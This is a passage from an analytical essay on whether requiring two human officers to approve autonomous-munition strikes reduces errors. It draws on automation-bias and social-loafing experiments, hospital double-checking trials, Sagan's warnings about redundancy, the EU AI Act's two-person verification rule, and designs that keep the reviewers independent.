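The experiment was a hard test for pairs because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and only the pilot could press the buttons. An officer with a separate veto and no other task might do better. A companion study used professional pilots, but they all worked in pairs, so it could not show what a second pilot added. Warning the students about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unreported events. Neither an order to verify the aid's instructions nor the word "Verify" on the screen made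 a significant difference.

People may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people checked an automated process alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the team did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better.

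Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second officer even if the officers' mistakes are only slightly correlated. Suppose each officer catches 80% of wrong targets when working alone but only 60% when working with a partner. If their mistakes are independent, both officers miss 16% of wrong targets, slightly fewer than the 20% that one officer misses alone. If their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.17, both miss 20%, the same as one officer alone.

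In the extreme case, each officer leaves the identification entirely to the other. *Redundancy As A Design Principle and An Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) lists this diffusion of responsibility among the risks of redundancy. To prevent it, each officer should have to state what they think the target is, instead of just agreeing with a colleague.

Rank can have the same effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. A lieutenant may also hesitate to question a colonel who has identified a target as a launcher.

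### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience of two-person checks than drone units do. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a significant benefit, one found none, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

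Nurses often do double checks together instead of separately. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes observations of more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital, most of which required independent double checks. Only 1% of the checks were truly independent, although an audit that counted signatures would have found almost perfect compliance. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went along. Double-checking was not associated with fewer errors.

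*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) then tested what happens when nurses do check separately. In simulations with 640 chances to notice an error, 82 nurses worked both alone and in pairs. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If each partner had missed errors independently, and as often as a nurse working alone, pairs would have caught about 89%. The observed 77.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in the formula above, although loafing probably caused some of the shortfall.

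The effect of pairing differed widely between experienced and junior nurses. Pairs of experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors, compared with 63.2% for experienced nurses alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67.0% in pairs and 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the junior nurses must have checked less carefully in pairs, because a tendency to miss the same errors cannot make a pair catch fewer than one of its members would alone. They did catch noticeably more errors alone than when they went first in a pair.

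The double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring it and let nurses decide when they want a second opinion, citing an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors over 40 months. That evidence comes from one unit without a random comparison, and hospitals have other safeguards, such as barcode scanners, that a drone unit may lack. A nurse can also compare a dose with a written prescription, but the officers have no similar record to check the vehicle on the road against. The trial is still the best evidence here on what a second reviewer adds, and it suggests a real but moderate gain among experienced people who check separately.

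### How redundancy can reduce safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his description of three ways this could happen.

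Adding a second authoriser, like adding a part to a machine, can cause the first to fail. Boeing gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more partly because an exploding engine can destroy the rest of the aircraft. Similarly, a confident officer can talk a doubtful one into approving an attack. The Patriot units that mistook an American jet for a missile in 2003 reportedly became more certain because of one another's reports.

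Sagan's other mechanisms are shirking, which the experiments on loafing support, and overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. He illustrates overcompensation with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster had wanted to delay the launch, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup seal, which the cold had also affected.

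A commander who knows that two officers will check each match could send the munition over a busier town, adding more risk than the second check removes. Suppose the software proposes 10 wrong targets over quiet country and 20 over the town. One officer who misses 20% of wrong targets would approve 2 wrong strikes in the country, on average. Two officers who each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would both approve an average of 2.4 over the town.

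Sagan's argument is stronger against long chains of approval than against a second approver. In his illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84% effective together, three are slightly less effective than two, and six are useless. Bunn replies that nobody has measured how strong the effect is. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, two guards are still more effective than one, and five together reach about 92%.

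### Designs that keep reviewers apart

The most direct way to reduce correlation is to give the officers separate evidence. One could watch the munition's video while the other uses a reconnaissance drone at a different angle, or recent records of how nearby buildings are used. A tree that hides the crane's hook from one camera may not hide it from the other. This costs more than having a second officer watch the same screen, but in the example above only new evidence can reveal the 10 targets that look right to everyone.

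With **different roles**, one officer identifies the vehicle and the other estimates civilian harm. Each has less to examine, and someone is certain to look for the school bus. But only one officer checks whether the vehicle is a crane, so if that officer misses 20% of cranes, the munition attacks those 20%. A force that also wants each judgement checked twice must have both officers answer both questions, or assign two people to each question.

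**Separate chains of command** protect an officer from pressure. The British and American officers at the Thor missile sites answered to different governments, so neither country could order the other's officer to agree. Similarly, in modern coalitions, a national representative called a "red card holder" can withdraw that country's forces from a strike. The coalition may then give the strike to another country's aircraft, so a red card does not necessarily stop the strike.

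An officer can also **answer before seeing the machine's view** or a colleague's. In the robot experiment described earlier, people answered first, but most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The force should therefore lock the second officer's first answer and send any disagreement for review. The second officer should also receive some vehicles that the software has rejected, while the first can concentrate on the matches.

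| Design | What it protects against | What the officers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | A misleading image or an outdated file | Orders and training |
| Different roles | One person having too much to examine | The same images and files; each question has only one reviewer |
| Separate chains of command | Pressure from a common superior | The same images and files |
| Answering first | Influence from the machine or a colleague | The same images and files |

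A force can check whether any of this works by planting false targets and recording each officer's answer separately. If each officer fails to catch 20 of 100 false targets, and 12 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Scoring officers individually should also discourage loafing, as it did in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*.

### Lawyers, senior officials and the EU's rule

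Armed forces already involve several people in planned strikes, but these people rarely review the strike independently. Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. It helps that a lawyer asks a different question from an intelligence analyst, but the lawyer usually relies on the analyst's file. If the file describes a school as a military base, as it reportedly did in Minab, a careful lawyer may well approve the attack. The lawyer also normally has no power to veto it.

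Senior approval brings in someone who knows more about the wider war and can answer for the political risk. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed permission from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. Staff may have dropped or changed the strikes they expected him to refuse, so the approvals don't prove he was careless. If they did, the rule worked mainly by making staff more careful before they asked. But a senior official who sees only a summary is unlikely to notice details in a photograph of the target, such as a playground.

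The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, requires a two-person check. The European Commission's *Article 14* forbids organisations to act on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In June 2026, the EU postponed the rule until December 2, 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Police and border forces are exempt if the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

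Requiring two people to verify a match "separately" is better than only requiring two signatures. But the Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule also doesn't require them to use different evidence, so two officers could satisfy it by separately comparing the same blurred photograph with the same suggested name. A military version should also specify what each person must examine.

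### Can a machine hold the second key?

A second program could compare the vehicle's radar reflection with that of a launcher while the first analyses the video. If the programs fail in different ways, the second may identify cranes that both the first program and the officer have mistaken for launchers. Fatigue and pressure from a senior officer would not affect it. But if engineers trained both programs on the same photographs, they may make the same mistakes, and a good decoy may fool both.

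A program can be a good second check for errors, but it cannot be a second authoriser, because it owes no legal duties and nobody can hold it responsible. A force should let the program block a strike or send it back for another look, but should not count its agreement as a human approval. The officer who approves the strike must have enough knowledge, evidence and time to make that decision alone.

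As with any added software check, officers may look less carefully once they know about the program. Designers could reduce this by withholding the program's result until the officer has answered. The useful measure is how many errors the officer and the program catch together, because a program that catches 10 more cranes does not help if it leads the officer to miss 15 more.

### Where two approvals fit

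For version A, the best time for a second approval is before launch, when there are often hours available. One officer could study the target profile and its test results while another uses separate sources to study the roads, schools and traffic in the search area. Both should then consider whether the limits on area, time and engagements are tight enough. This would help with dangers that someone can foresee, such as a bus route, but not with a bus that arrives unexpectedly 40 minutes after launch.

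In version B, two officers can review each match if the munition can circle while they work. They should work at the same time, so that the force waits only for the slower one. Still, if each officer answers within 30 seconds 80% of the time, and their speeds are independent, both will have answered by then only 64% of the time. That delay is usually acceptable for a parked launcher near a town, where a mistake could kill many people and a refusal usually means looking again. Over an empty desert, one well-informed officer may be enough. A second approval is also worth requiring when someone wants to extend the search or move it to another valley.

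The force also needs enough people. If it requires two reviews of each match without adding staff, each officer has about half as long per review. Suppose officers miss 20% of wrong targets at the normal pace but 35% when they hurry. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, two hurried officers will both miss about 24% of wrong targets, which is more than the 20% missed by one officer working at the normal pace. A commander who is short of experienced reviewers should give one of them more time before adding a second.

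There is no time for a second person to approve each shot from a ship's gun defending against missiles, and usually none once a munition is in its dive. The ship's officers can still require two people to agree before switching the gun to automatic mode, if they can do so before an attack begins. The decision is harder when the target is a launcher about to fire, because people elsewhere may die during the wait for a second approval. The commander should decide before the mission whether one approval is enough in such an emergency, and define what counts as an emergency. Otherwise, officers under pressure may call every case an emergency.

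Stopping an attack should never require two people. If either officer sees the bus during the dive, that officer must be able to abort the strike without waiting for the other to agree.
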